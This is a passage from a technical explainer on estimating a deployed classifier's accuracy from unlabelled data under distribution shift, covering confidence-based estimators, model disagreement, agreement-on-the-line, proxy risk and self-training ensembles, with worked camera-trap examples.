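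On Nonliving-26 with new subpopulations, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 31.4 points for AC, 16.6 for ATC, 17.8 for COT and 10.5 for COTT. On some Nonliving-26 datasets, ATC estimated an error rate of around 10% when the true rate was close to 100%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 photos, COT's estimates were the most accurate, with an error of 2.1 points, compared with 6.6 for ATC.

The assumption about class frequencies can also make the estimate wrong. If the new site is windy and 80% of its photos really are empty, the model in the example may have made no mistakes, but COT still gives an error of 34%. Class frequencies also differ between source and target in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. COTT was off by 4.7 points there because it overestimated the error, while AC was off by 1.5.

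Camera traps are a difficult case for COT because the share of empty photos and the mix of species both vary between sites. Leest and colleagues note that research on performance estimation has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from. They instead study changes in the population and faults in the data that occur together.

### Radar detectors in changing seas

Tests on radar detectors show how much class frequencies can add when they are stable. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 71 recordings that a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over three days, in seas ranging from fairly calm to rough. The detector must distinguish echoes off targets, such as ships and steel buoys, from reflections off the waves, which change with the weather. Zang and colleagues trained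 eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70.

They compared AC, DoC and ATC with two estimators called POT and TPOT, which use the same formulas as COT and COTT. To measure estimation error, they grouped the test recordings into ranges by the detector's true error rate, calculated the mean estimation error within each range, and averaged over the ranges. Recordings on which the detector failed badly therefore count for more than in an ordinary MAE, and the figures are not comparable with those above.

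| Number of classes | AC | DoC | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 31.45 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 32.50 | 28.79 | 4.67 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 33.74 | 29.09 | 7.94 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 35.11 | 31.41 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

The detectors stayed confident while making more and more mistakes. AC's error grew as the predicted class frequencies drifted from the true ones, but POT's error showed no such trend. ATC improved on AC but still greatly underestimated the error rate on the worst recordings, where an operator most needs a warning.

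Zang and colleagues assume that class proportions barely change between training and deployment. They point out an error that their method may miss even if this assumption holds. If a detector swapped two equally common types of target, it would get all of them wrong, but its predicted class frequencies would still look right.

### Other recent estimators and benchmarks

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures, including the four above. For each model, they used R² to assess how closely each measure followed a straight-line relationship with the model's true accuracy across target datasets, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average R² was 0.863 for AC, 0.865 for DoC, 0.891 for ATC and 0.971 for COT. A measure with a high R² can still give inaccurate estimates, because the fitted line may be far from the line where estimated and true accuracy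 are equal.

The *nuclear norm* was the best measure, at 0.984. It is the sum of the singular values of a table that holds the model's probabilities, with one row per photo and one column per class. The singular values measure how much the rows vary in different directions. Their sum is large when the model is confident and its answers cover many classes. Estimating accuracy from the sum requires fitting a line on labeled datasets.

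The averages don't show the large differences between models. For ConvNeXt, an image network, ATC had an R² of 0.409 on the standard corrupted ImageNet photos, but 0.982 on another set whose corruptions take the depth of the scene into account. Testing ATC only on the second set would have given a badly misleading picture of how well it works on the first.

Deng and colleagues also made some classes much rarer than others in the target data. COT and the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. AC and DoC continued to track accuracy.

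The pattern was similar when 66 models were ranked on photos from new camera traps, where some species are far more common than others. The rank correlation with true performance, measured by macro F1, was 0.912 for AC, 0.876 for the nuclear norm, 0.864 for COT and 0.835 for ATC. A measure based only on how evenly the predictions were spread over the species had a correlation of −0.415, so it tended to rank better models lower. On tumour slides from a new hospital, the nuclear norm did much better than AC and ATC, with a correlation of 0.772 compared with 0.192 and 0.111.

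A network trained on unbalanced data also tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one, so a single correction or cut-off suits neither. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fit a separate correction or cut-off for each predicted class. They tested this on 197 shifts, using corrupted CIFAR photos and skin-lesion images from seven other collections. The mean estimation error fell from 4.38 to 3.50 points for ATC, from 4.45 to 2.93 for ATC with temperature scaling, and from 10.40 to 9.76 for DoC.

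When the target contained only the two rarest classes, the correction reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large. Setting a separate correction for each class also requires enough labelled source examples of that class. Li and colleagues suggest sharing one correction among several classes when they have too few examples, which would be necessary for many species in camera-trap data.

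*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* also uses predictions from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on pairs of images and captions. The method rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the deployed model's on the target data, then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about a photo. It scores each photo by how well the deployed model's probabilities match this average, and applies a cut-off as ATC does. Across ten benchmarks, the mean error was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for COTT. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another model of the same type, raised the error to 7.32, a larger difference than the one between the two methods.

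### Confidence as an error detector

Confidence can also flag individual mistakes. The usual baseline, *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, flags every answer with a confidence below a cut-off. Garg and colleagues point out that ATC is equivalent to MSP with a particular cut-off. In the ten-photo example, a cut-off of 0.75 flags five target photos. Four of them are errors, and the method misses one other error, so precision and recall are both 0.8.

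A cut-off chosen on source data can be in the wrong place after a shift. In the version of the example where the model is also wrong about the photos at 0.88 and 0.82, the old cut-off catches only four of seven errors. Moving it to 0.90 would catch six, with one false alarm, and make the accuracy estimate exact. But choosing that cut-off requires knowing the accuracy, which is what we wanted to estimate.

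*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for methods that return a set of possible labels for each input and use a separate cut-off for each class. If the shift can be of any kind, no amount of unlabelled target data determines the right cut-offs. Under pure label shift, the source cut-offs still work approximately, because the distribution of scores within each class does not change.

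Sometimes no cut-off works, because the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This could happen if a new species looks very much like a common one from the old cameras. When there are only two classes, temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it does not change the order of the confidences.

*Trust Score*, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the softmax probability with distances to the training data:

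Trust Score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, after discarding examples in sparsely populated regions. Suppose the model classifies a photo as a zebra, and in the network's feature space the photo is 2 units from the nearest zebra and 3 units from the nearest impala. If impala is the closest other class, the score is 3/2 = 1.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one, which suggests a mistake.

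Trust Score can flag a confident answer because it does not use the softmax. But it also needs a cut-off, and a shift can change the scores without changing which answers are right. If a new background moves the photo's features 10 units in a direction unrelated to the animal, the distances become about 10.2 and 10.4, and the score drops to 1.02. A cut-off of 1.2 that worked well at the old cameras would flag this photo, even though its features are still closer to those of the other zebras than to those of the impalas.

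## What does disagreement between models reveal about their errors?

When two models give different answers for the same photo, at least one is wrong. When they agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake, and we can't tell which without labels. To estimate accuracy from disagreement, we therefore need an assumption about how often the models are both wrong about the same photo.

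### The agreement identity

Suppose the deployed model f and a second model h both sort photos into "empty" and "animal". A *check model* is a second model like h, whose disagreement with f we treat as a sign of error. With only two classes, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = 1 − error of f − error of h + 2 × rate at which both err.

The last term is needed because each of the two error rates includes the photos that both models get wrong, even though the models agree on those photos. Since the accuracy of f is one minus its error,

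accuracy of f − agreement = error of h − 2 × rate at which both err.

This is true of any two-class models on any data. Here it is for two models that each get 20% of photos wrong.

| Per 100 photos | No shared errors | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 64 | 70 | 80 |
| Only f wrong | 20 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Only h wrong | 20 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
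| Both wrong | 0 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Agreement | 60% | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy of f | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the errors are independent, h is wrong on 20% of the photos that f gets wrong, which is 4% of all photos, and the models agree on 68% of all photos. Agreement equals f's accuracy only when f shares exactly half of h's errors. If f shares more than half, agreement overestimates f's accuracy, and if the two models make identical errors, the estimate is 100%.

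Shared mistakes are therefore the main weakness of these methods. They are also likely, because models trained on the same photos can learn the same shortcuts. If both models learned to recognise an animal partly by the background at the old cameras, a new background can cause both to misidentify the animal.

Disagreement can also flag f's individual errors, but the check model h has to be more accurate than f for most of the flags to be correct. When f and h have the same error rate, half of their disagreements are h's mistakes, so the precision is 0.5 in each of the first three columns. Recall falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.5 as the models share more errors, and in the last column the models never disagree, so no errors are flagged. If h instead gets only 5 photos wrong, 2 of which f also gets wrong, the models disagree on 21 photos. f is wrong on 18 of them, which gives a precision of 0.86 and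 a recall of 0.9.

With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, for example if one calls a zebra an impala and the other calls it a wildebeest. The agreement rate overestimates the accuracy of f if the models give the same wrong answer more often than h is wrong and f is right.

### Error rates from three classifiers

Two classifiers have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine their two error rates, even if we assume that their errors are independent. Adding a third classifier gives three agreement rates, and *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) showed that, under the same assumption, these are enough to find all three error rates exactly.

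Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two classifiers and a₁₂ their agreement rate. If their errors are independent, both err at a rate of e₁ × e₂, and the agreement identity becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of photos, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the third leaves

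(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8 and e₁ = 10%. The same steps give e₂ = 20% and e₃ = 30%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 90%, 80% and 70%. Both solutions fit because the three classifiers would agree with one another just as often if each reversed all its answers. Platanios and colleagues exclude the second solution by assuming that every classifier is right more than half the time.

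The independence assumption is harder to defend. Suppose three classifiers each get 20% of photos wrong, and all three get the same 10% wrong. Each pair then agrees on 80% of photos, and the formula gives an error rate of about 11% for each classifier, a little over half the true rate.

Platanios and colleagues also developed a method that does not require independent errors. It uses the agreement rate of every group of two or more classifiers. The unknowns are each classifier's error rate and, for each group, the rate at which all members err together. Four classifiers give 11 agreement rates and 15 unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. The method picks the solution in which the errors are closest to independent, by minimising the sum, over all groups, of the squared difference between the joint error rate and the product of the individual error rates.

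The estimates were tested on NELL, a system that learns facts from the web. Four classifiers judged whether a noun phrase belonged to a category such as "river" or "beverage". One used the spelling of the phrase, and the other three used the adjectives, verbs or other words that appear with it. There were 15 categories, each with about 19,000 to 22,000 labelled examples for checking the estimates. The formula for three independent classifiers was off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the possible range. The method that allows for dependence was off by 0.49 points, and by 0.82 when it had only 50 examples per category. It also ranked the four classifiers correctly by accuracy in every category.

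In a second, harder test, eight classifiers had to match recordings of brain activity to the passage of a novel that the person was reading. The average error was 4.36 points with all eight classifiers and 10.97 points with four of them.

The method works best when the classifiers use different evidence, as they did in NELL. It would not help with the three classifiers that share half their errors. A solution with fully independent errors fits their agreement rates perfectly, so the method would return that solution and still estimate an error rate of 11%.

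### Why two training runs disagree about as often as each errs

Most developers do not have several classifiers that use different evidence, but they can train the same network twice. If each network has an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate can be anywhere between 0 and 2ε. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal found that the disagreement rate is close to ε for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this is approximately true even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order in which they see the examples. They call this result the *generalisation disagreement equality*.

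The table shows results, in percentage points, for 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos. The last column gives an upper limit on the gap between error and disagreement, derived from how well calibrated the ensemble is.

| What differs between runs | Error | Disagreement | Gap | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Data only | 34.1 | 35.4 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
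| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Order of examples only | 33.5 | 30.2 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Networks trained on the same data disagree slightly less often than they make mistakes, so using disagreement to estimate error overestimates their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In experiments across many network designs, their error rate was usually 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate. Disagreement also tracked small changes in error when Jiang and colleagues varied the network's width or depth.

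Nakkiran and Bansal found many photos on which disagreement between runs was higher than error, and many on which it was lower. These differences cancel out overall. The photos therefore cannot all be either so easy that every run gets them right or so hard that every run picks a class at random, because disagreement would then equal error on each photo.

Jiang and colleagues proved that two random training runs disagree, on average, as often as a single run is wrong, provided the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. For example, if 80% of runs classify a photo as empty and 20% as containing an animal, two random runs disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Calibration means that 80% of the photos with this split really are empty. A random run has a 20% chance of being wrong on each empty photo and an 80% chance on each animal photo, so its expected error rate is also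 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The same calculation works for every other split. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the equality from a theorem about bias and variance, but also assumes calibration.

If the ensemble is overconfident, the equality fails. Suppose only 60% of those photos are really empty. The runs still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate is now 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

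The theorem is about averages over many training runs, but in the experiments a single pair of runs was usually enough to estimate the error. Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain this, because an ensemble of only two networks is badly calibrated.

### Kirsch and Gal's reply

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) argues that the theorem is of little practical use, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on the target data requires target labels, and with those we could measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the final version of their paper.

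Kirsch and Gal also gave a much shorter proof, which shows how closely disagreement is related to confidence. If an ensemble gives the classes probabilities pₖ, the chance that two random votes differ is 1 − Σₖ pₖ². This is also a single run's expected error rate if the ensemble's probabilities are correct. As an estimate of error, the disagreement rate therefore depends on calibration in the same way that average confidence does, and the theorem also applies to one network's softmax probabilities.

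To test whether calibration can be taken for granted, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 photos and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photos of the same ten classes. They began with the photos on which the networks agreed most and gradually added those with more disagreement. The calibration error grew as they did, even on CIFAR-10, and was much worse on CINIC-10. ImageNet and PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, showed the same pattern. Calibration was thus worst on the images that caused the most disagreement, and an accuracy estimate matters most for those images.

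However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. So the near-equality is more robust than the theorem can explain. Kirsch and Gal mainly criticise the explanation and the idea that it tells us when to trust the estimate.

Results under distribution shift are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of the four image styles in PACS and tested them on the others. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate approximately equalled the test error, except when they were trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photos. Garg and colleagues also found that disagreement was far less reliable on unfamiliar subpopulations than on new photos of familiar ones.

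### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach does not require disagreement to equal error. It uses the way agreement *changes* between source and target to predict how accuracy changes.

The idea builds on *accuracy-on-the-line*, a pattern that Miller and colleagues documented in 2021. If we plot many models' source accuracy against their target accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line. We could use this line to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but drawing it requires target labels.

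In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on source data against how often they agreed on target data. When the networks' source and target accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement line can be computed without labels, so it can be used in place of the accuracy line.

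The lines are straightest after a *probit* transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on source data and on target data, and apply the probit transformation to both rates.
2. Fit a line through these points, with slope a and intercept b.
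3. Estimate each network's target accuracy from Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of source photos and 69.1% of target photos, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 81.6%. The probits of these rates give the points (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.9), and the line through them has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with a source accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Its estimated target probit is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%.

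ALine-S uses a network's own target predictions only through the fitted line. ALine-D uses them more directly. For each pair, it estimates the average of the two target accuracies, in probit terms, as

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)].

The formula starts from how often the pair agrees on the target data and corrects for the difference between accuracy and agreement on the source data. Each pair gives one equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy.

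The next table compares the slopes of the two lines and gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of three estimators. "Agreement" is the plain agreement rate of two networks. R² measures how closely the agreement rates fit a straight line.

| Target data | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Agreement R² | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photos) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
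| CIFAR-10.2 (new photos) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photos) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, added fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

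On datasets where the agreement rates form a line, ALine-D's estimates are usually within about 2 points of the true accuracy. ATC comes close on most of these datasets, but ALine-D is better for networks with low target accuracy. Plain agreement is much worse than both, which suggests that most of ALine-D's accuracy comes from its correction using source data.

Most of these experiments used over 150 networks, which few developers have. But Baek and colleagues also got good results from a single training run by saving the network at intervals and comparing the saved versions. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

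The slopes seem to match only for neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same accuracy line, but their agreement lines had different slopes. The disagreement equality cannot explain the match, because the slopes also match for networks of different designs, whose agreement does not equal their accuracy.

### Where the line fails

The agreement rates did not form a line for tumour slides from new hospitals or for photos from new camera traps, and ALine-D's estimates were off by about 5 points on both. On the camera-trap photos, the earlier method of average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.46 points, although Baek and colleagues describe ALine-D as better than the earlier methods even on these datasets.

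*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which the target photos contain random noise. Networks that were 92% to 95% accurate on clean photos were anywhere from 10% to 50% accurate on noisy ones, so source accuracy was of very little use for predicting target accuracy.

A theorem by Miller and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose two classes have bell-shaped distributions of inputs, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where s is the distance from the boundary to the centre of a class divided by the spread of the inputs in that direction. If a shift multiplies all these distances by α and all spreads by γ, every classifier's s changes by the same factor, α/γ, and the accuracies form a perfect line. Random noise instead adds the same spread in all directions.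 This matters most in directions where the original photos varied little, so it harms some classifiers much more than others.

Kim and colleagues found that *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts some of a network's parameters using the unlabelled target data, often restores the linear relationship. On the tumour slides, R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On the noisy photos, the estimation error fell from 11.99 to 2.34 points. After adaptation, the shift in the networks' features was close to the simple rescaling in the theorem. However, these estimates are for the adapted networks, so an ecologist could apply them to the original model only by assuming that adaptation barely changed its accuracy.

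Baek and colleagues recommend checking whether the agreement rates form a line before trusting the estimate. This check would have flagged both failures in the table. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) states the rule in its strongest form, that accuracies form a line if and only if agreement rates do.

That cannot be true for every shift, because agreement does not depend on the labels. In the earlier example with thick vegetation at one site and wind at another, any set of models would have the same agreement rates at both sites but different accuracies, even if the agreement line were perfect.

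Lee, Moniri and colleagues confirmed this in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), in experiments with simplified networks in which only the last layer learns and the outputs are numbers, not classes. On tumour slides and on foggy photos from a smaller version of ImageNet, the networks' disagreement lay on a line, but their prediction error showed no clear line. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the labels depend on the inputs.

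They also proved when a disagreement line exists for such networks under covariate shift. The line is exact if there are more features than training examples and no penalty on large weights, and approximate if there is a small penalty. With fewer features than examples, there is no line. When the line exists, it has the same slope as the error line but may have a different intercept, which would shift every estimate in the same direction. Kim and colleagues never saw mismatched intercepts in their experiments with deep networks, so this may be rare in practice.

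In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found a common situation in which agreement between models consistently overestimates their accuracy. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a shortcut worked for 90% of the examples. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. The shortcut worked for only half of the examples in the target data.

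Source accuracy is a poor indicator of how much a model relies on the shortcut. A model that gets 95% of the typical examples and 40% of the unusual ones right has a source accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. A model that gets 97% and 22% right has the same source accuracy, but on the target data, where the two kinds of example are equally common, the first model's accuracy is 67.5% and the second's is 59.5%. When Liang and colleagues plotted accuracy on the typical examples against accuracy on the unusual ones, the points formed a crescent, which was more curved when the shortcut was stronger.

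The agreement identity suggests why the estimates are too high. Two models that rely on the background will both label an outdoor cat as a dog. As the target includes more such photos, the models share more mistakes, so their agreement stays high while their accuracy falls.

The accuracy line can even slope downward, with models that have higher source accuracy tending to have lower target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this for images of digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label, when some training labels were also wrong and the models fitted them perfectly. The usual upward slope returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

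No general theory yet predicts how much models will agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that work on the disagreement equality and agreement-on-the-line does not give conditions under which independently trained models agree.

### Proxy risk

Unlike the methods above, the method in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) trains a check model to disagree with f as much as it plausibly can. It uses the resulting disagreement rate, called the *proxy risk*, as the estimate of f's error rate.

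What counts as plausible depends on representation matching. A check model must classify the source data well, and its features for source and target photos must look alike. Many different networks can meet both conditions and still label the target photos differently. We don't know which of them is right, so the method looks for the one that is least favourable to f:

1. Train a check model with DANN, so that it has a low source error and well-matched features.
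2. Continue training it to disagree with f on as many target photos as possible, with a penalty for source errors and for mismatched features.
3. Discard any version for which the sum of source error and weighted mismatch exceeds a chosen limit, and record the highest disagreement among the rest.

The photos on which the final check model disagrees with f are the predicted errors.

**The bound.** If f is wrong about a photo, then either f disagrees with the check model or the check model is wrong too. The error of f is therefore at most its disagreement with the check model plus the check model's own error. This is true for every check model, including the best one that meets the conditions, so

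error of f ≤ highest disagreement + error of the best check model.

Suppose the highest disagreement is 35%, and the best check model is wrong on 5% of the target photos. Then f is wrong on at most 40% of them. Chuang and colleagues also proved that the proxy risk is within the worst check model's target error of the true error. If that model is wrong on 10% of the photos, this bound puts the true error of f between 25% and 45%.

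Neither number is available in practice, because measuring a check model's target error requires target labels. The bound therefore replaces one unknown error rate with another. Chuang and colleagues assume that good check models exist, on the grounds that representation matching often works well. This assumption about the shift is doubtful for camera traps, where changing class frequencies can spoil the matching.

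The proxy risk usually overestimates the error of f, and so underestimates its accuracy, because it takes the highest disagreement. The size of the overestimate depends on how many different check models meet the conditions. A larger set is more likely to include a good model, which makes the second term of the bound smaller, but it is also more likely to include a model that disagrees with f for no good reason.

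A very flexible network can make the problem extreme. Chuang and colleagues describe a two-class example in which such a network matches the source and target features perfectly but swaps the classes, so it misclassifies every target example. If f were always right on the target, a check model using this network would disagree with it on every example, and the proxy risk would be 100%. A network restricted to linear transformations cannot swap the classes and classifies the target correctly.

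In the proxy risk experiments, adding layers to the feature extractor first lowered the check models' error on the target data, then raised it. Applying proxy risk a second time, to the check models themselves, makes it possible to choose the number of layers without labels. When the network was too complex, the method slightly overestimated the error of f, the model being evaluated, as the theory predicts.

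Proxy risk can also underestimate f's error. If every check model that meets the conditions relies on the same misleading background as f, none will disagree with f on the photos it mislabels because of that background. Training check models to disagree with f helps only if at least one that meets the conditions uses different evidence.

The training in step 2 rewards disagreement with f whether or not f is wrong, so it can also flag correct predictions as errors. Chen and colleagues' self-training ensemble uses pseudo-labels to try to confine the disagreement to f's errors.

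## How does a self-training ensemble find a model's errors?

A self-training ensemble finds a deployed model's errors by comparing its answers with the majority vote of several other models. Where the vote differs, the method flags the deployed model's answer as an error. It then retrains the other models on the flagged inputs, which helps them find more errors in the next round.

A check model learns from the same labelled source data as the deployed model f, so it is usually right on the photos that f gets right, but it also tends to repeat f's mistakes. Agreement between the two models then overstates f's accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore designed their method to increase disagreement on the photos that f gets wrong without changing agreement on the rest.

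### Two ways to expose a mistake

An ensemble can expose f's mistake by classifying the photo correctly. This is possible when the source data contain enough information to do so, even though f failed to use it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images from sunny days and then tested on images from rainy days. The objects are the same, so a model that adapts to the rain can recognise them.

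An ensemble can also expose a mistake when its models disagree with each other. If a new camera photographs a species that does not appear in the source data, no model can name it correctly. But the source labels don't determine which wrong answer a model gives, so models trained from different random starting points may give different ones. If most of them disagree with f, the ensemble detects f's error even though none of its models has the right answer.

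Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and measured how often pairs of them gave different answers. These networks disagreed much more often than versions of one network saved at different points in a single training run. Checking for disagreement can still miss errors, however, because the models may all have learned the same shortcut as f and agree on the same wrong answer.

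### The algorithm

The method needs the labelled source data D, the unlabelled target photos, f's answers on those photos, a number of rounds T and a number of models N. It keeps a set R of flagged photos with their pseudo-labels, which is empty at the start. Each round has three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of N models on D and R.
2. Let the models vote on every target photo.
3. Empty R. Then add every photo on which the vote differs from f's answer, using the winning answer as its pseudo-label.

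After T rounds, the photos in R are the predicted errors, and the estimated accuracy is the fraction of target photos outside R.

The first ensemble has no pseudo-labels to learn from, so the first round only compares f with an ordinary ensemble. Self-training begins in the second round. Step 3 rebuilds R from scratch each round, so a photo flagged in one round can drop out in the next if the ensemble's vote then matches f's answer.

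The "majority" vote picks the answer that the most models give, even if fewer than half of them give it. If two of five models give f's answer and the other three each give a different one, f's answer wins and the photo is not flagged. The general version of the method instead flags a photo when the share of models agreeing with f falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would flag the photo in this example and give it a random pseudo-label other than f's answer. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues got almost the same results from both versions, with an average estimation error of 2.6 points for the 0.5 cut-off and 2.3 for the vote. They preferred the vote because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

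### Two rounds on ten photos

Here is an invented example with five models and ten photos from a new camera. The method has no access to the true species. The deployed model is right on photos 1 to 6 and wrong on photos 7 to 10, so its accuracy is 60%.

| Photo | True species | f's answer | Votes in round 1 | Pseudo-label after round 1 | Votes in round 2 | Flagged after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
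| 1 to 5 | various | right on all five | all agree with f | none | all agree with f | no |
| 6 | zebra | zebra | impala 3, zebra 2 | impala | impala 4, zebra 1 | yes (false alarm) |
| 7 | impala | empty | impala 4, empty 1 | impala | impala 5 | yes |
| 8 | aardvark | impala | wildebeest 2, impala 1, zebra 1, empty 1 | wildebeest | wildebeest 4, zebra 1 | yes |
| 9 | impala | empty | empty 3, impala 2 | none | impala 4, empty 1 | yes |
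| 10 | wildebeest | zebra | zebra 5 | none | zebra 5 | no (missed error) |

After round 1, the ensemble has flagged photos 6, 7 and 8, which gives an estimated accuracy of 70%. It flagged photo 7 because its label was correct and differed from f's, and photo 8 because its members disagreed with one another. Aardvarks do not appear in the source data, so the pseudo-label "wildebeest" is wrong, but f's answer is also wrong.

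In round 2, the models also train on the three pseudo-labels. Photos 7 and 9 both show an impala in tall grass, so after training on photo 7, the models now recognise the impala in photo 9. On photo 8 they mostly predict "wildebeest", which still differs from f's answer, so the photo stays flagged.

Photo 6 shows how self-training can reinforce a false alarm. After training on its wrong pseudo-label, one more model predicts that label. The many correctly labelled zebras in the source data have the opposite effect, and in another run they might have changed the vote back to "zebra".

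Photo 10 shows a wildebeest at a waterhole, where the old cameras mostly photographed zebras. Like f, all five models rely on the background and answer "zebra". They never flag the photo, so it never gets a pseudo-label, and nothing in the training discourages that answer. Further rounds would help only if the pseudo-labels of other photos happened to make the models rely less on the background.

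The final estimate of 60% is correct only because the missed error and the false alarm cancel out. Precision and recall are both 0.75.

Chen and colleagues observed the same process with a model trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and deployed on MNIST-M (similar digits on coloured backgrounds). About 94% of the pseudo-labels were correct in each of three rounds. The accuracy of the ensemble's vote rose from 89.6% to 93.5% and then 94.5%. Two models from the ensemble disagreed on less than 5% of the pseudo-labelled images, but on more than 26% of the model's errors that the ensemble had not flagged. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on the pseudo-labels leaves the models disagreeing about the remaining images. The figures fit this explanation, but the remaining images may simply be harder to classify.

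### Building the ensemble from random starting points

The simpler way to build the ensemble is *random initialisation*. The developer trains N networks on the source data, each from a different random starting point. In each round, every network then trains for one more pass over the data, called an epoch, to minimise

average loss on D + γ × average loss on R.

The loss on a photo is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the photo's label or pseudo-label. It is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. The first term keeps the networks accurate on the source data, so they continue to agree with f where f is right. The second term trains them towards the pseudo-labels, so they disagree with f on the flagged photos. The weight γ is small because some pseudo-labels are wrong and the networks don't have to fit them all.

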